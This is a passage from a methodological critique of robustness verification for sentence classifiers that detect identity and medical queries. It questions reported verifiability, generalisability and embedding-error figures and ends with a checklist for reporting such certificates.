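| Generalisability | 21.65% (9,530 of 44,013) | 70.6% (10,964 of 15,530) |
| Embedding error | 0.09% (3 of 3,400) | 0% (0 of 989) |
| Unwanted rewordings in proved regions | 101 of 40,270 | 0 of 12,709 |
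| Label unchanged according to judges, before filtering | 70% to 88% | 74% to 97.5% |

The identity classifier catches 94% of reworded test questions, but Marabou verified only 22% of its regions. The unverified regions may contain real messages that the classifier would miss, or only vectors that no message produces. Without a count of undecided cases, readers also can't tell how many of these regions contain a counterexample.

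The 0.09% embedding error looks negligible partly because its denominator includes unproved regions. The count of 3,400 regions also seems wrong. Applying six word changes to each identity question produced 17,340 sentences, which implies 2,890 questions, and the total volume of the ε-cubes is also 2,890 times the volume of one cube. If Marabou proved 21.89% of 2,890 regions, it proved about 633. Three of those, or 0.5%, contain unwanted rewordings, 101 in total.

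### Generalisability measured on known rewordings

In the sample report, generalisability is almost equal to verifiability. The same is true for other classifiers, shown here without the filter:

| Dataset, encoder and training | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, 22 million parameters, ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, 22 million, adversarial | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical, 1.3 billion, adversarial | 20.19% | 20.17% |
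| R-U-A-Robot, 22 million, ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| R-U-A-Robot, 22 million, adversarial | 15.92% | 19.00% |

The most likely reason is that Casadio and colleagues scored the boxes on the same rewordings they had used to draw them. They describe generalisability as a measure for unseen sentences, but their definition allows any collection V. They use the same notation for the rewordings in V and those inside the boxes, and the totals match exactly. The typos, paraphrases and word changes generated for the positive training sentences add up to 44,013 for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for Medical. Vicuna did not return a fixed number of paraphrases per sentence, so a new batch would be very unlikely to give the same totals.

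Each box is drawn to contain all of a sentence's rewordings, so they all count as covered when the verifier proves the box. Generalisability is therefore mostly verifiability with a different denominator. Generalisability can be somewhat higher for identity questions, probably because many of them are similar and their rewordings also fall into one another's boxes.

The filtered medical results fit this explanation. The filter kept 96.2% of the rewordings, and Casadio and colleagues drew the boxes around those but scored the boxes on the full collection. If the boxes covered only kept rewordings, generalisability would be 96.2% of 73.47%, or 70.7%, which is close to the reported 70.6%.

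Filtering raised generalisability even though it made the boxes smaller. This surprised Casadio and colleagues, who suggest that the boxes became more precise. A simpler explanation is that Marabou verified more boxes once they were smaller, so the rewordings inside those additional boxes were counted too.

Coverage of new rewordings could be much lower. A typical box surrounds about 17 points in 30 dimensions. If the coordinates were independent, a new rewording of the same kind would fall inside the box only 3% of the time, by the same calculation used for the boxes around harmful prompts. The true share is probably higher, because the coordinates are related and other boxes may contain the rewording. The earlier medical experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Its boxes were drawn around paraphrases and contained 28.74% of a collection that also included typos and word changes, even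 with unproved boxes counted.

Scoring the regions on held-out rewordings from a different generator might remedy this, though Casadio and colleagues do not propose it. Researchers could draw boxes around Vicuna's paraphrases of training sentences, then ask people or another language model to reword the test sentences. After checking the labels, they would report what share of the new sentences falls inside proved regions. For identity questions, a first test could use the 370 messages that crowd workers wrote for the R-U-A-Robot study.

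Kezins and colleagues did part of this by scoring their boxes on held-out harmful prompts. But these prompts came from the same dataset as the others, so the test does not show whether the boxes cover harmful prompts from another source.

### How far to trust a low embedding error

Embedding error can only detect unwanted sentences that someone thought to include in the test set. The 12,709 medical test sentences are rewordings of 1,052 messages. If we treat these messages as independent, zero hits would rule out, with 95% confidence, a hit rate above about 0.3% among similar messages. Zero hits would be weak evidence about near misses such as "my laptop has caught a virus", which a good test would include deliberately.

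The test sentences for R-U-A-Robot have another problem. After word changes to messages that do not ask about identity, only 12.5% of the new sentences had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original, compared with 99% or more for identity questions and for both medical classes. Something probably went wrong with this batch, which makes up 43% of the test sentences. The embedding error is unaffected if the only mistake was comparing the new sentences with the wrong originals, but if the sentences themselves are faulty, the test is weaker than its size suggests.

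Labelling mistakes can also make the error look too high. The dataset labels "are robot you you a" as a message that does not ask about identity, but Casadio and colleagues note that an identity question with altered words may look very similar. People should therefore read the unwanted sentences found in a region before counting them as errors, which takes only a few minutes for three regions.

### Checklist

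The columns separate deterministic certificates for listed edits, certificates for balls around word vectors, smoothing certificates, and certificates for regions of sentence vectors.

| Item to report | Edits | Word-vector balls | Smoothing | Sentence regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts; for filters, also recall, precision and false-alarm rate | yes | yes | yes, for the smoothed classifier | yes |
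| Certified accuracy on held-out texts | at several edit limits | at several values of ε | at several edit limits | with regions around test sentences of every class |
| Accuracy under attack on the same perturbation set | yes | yes | yes, for the smoothed classifier | yes, searching inside each region |
| Exact perturbation set | edit rules and word lists | ε, distance measure and words covered | edit rules, limits and type of noise | generator, filter, shape and encoder version |
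| Undecided cases | yes, with time limit | yes, with time limit | texts with too close a vote | yes, with time limit |
| Human check that labels stay the same | yes | for the words inside the ball | yes | yes |
| Share of new rewordings inside proved regions | optional, as a test of the edit rules | yes | optional; needed if the noise is on vectors | yes, from a different generator |
| Embedding error | no | yes, including antonyms | only if the noise is on vectors | yes, for all regions and for proved ones |
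| Size | variants per text | ε relative to the distance between words | number of edits | side of a cube with the same volume |
| Confidence level and number of copies | no | no | yes | no |
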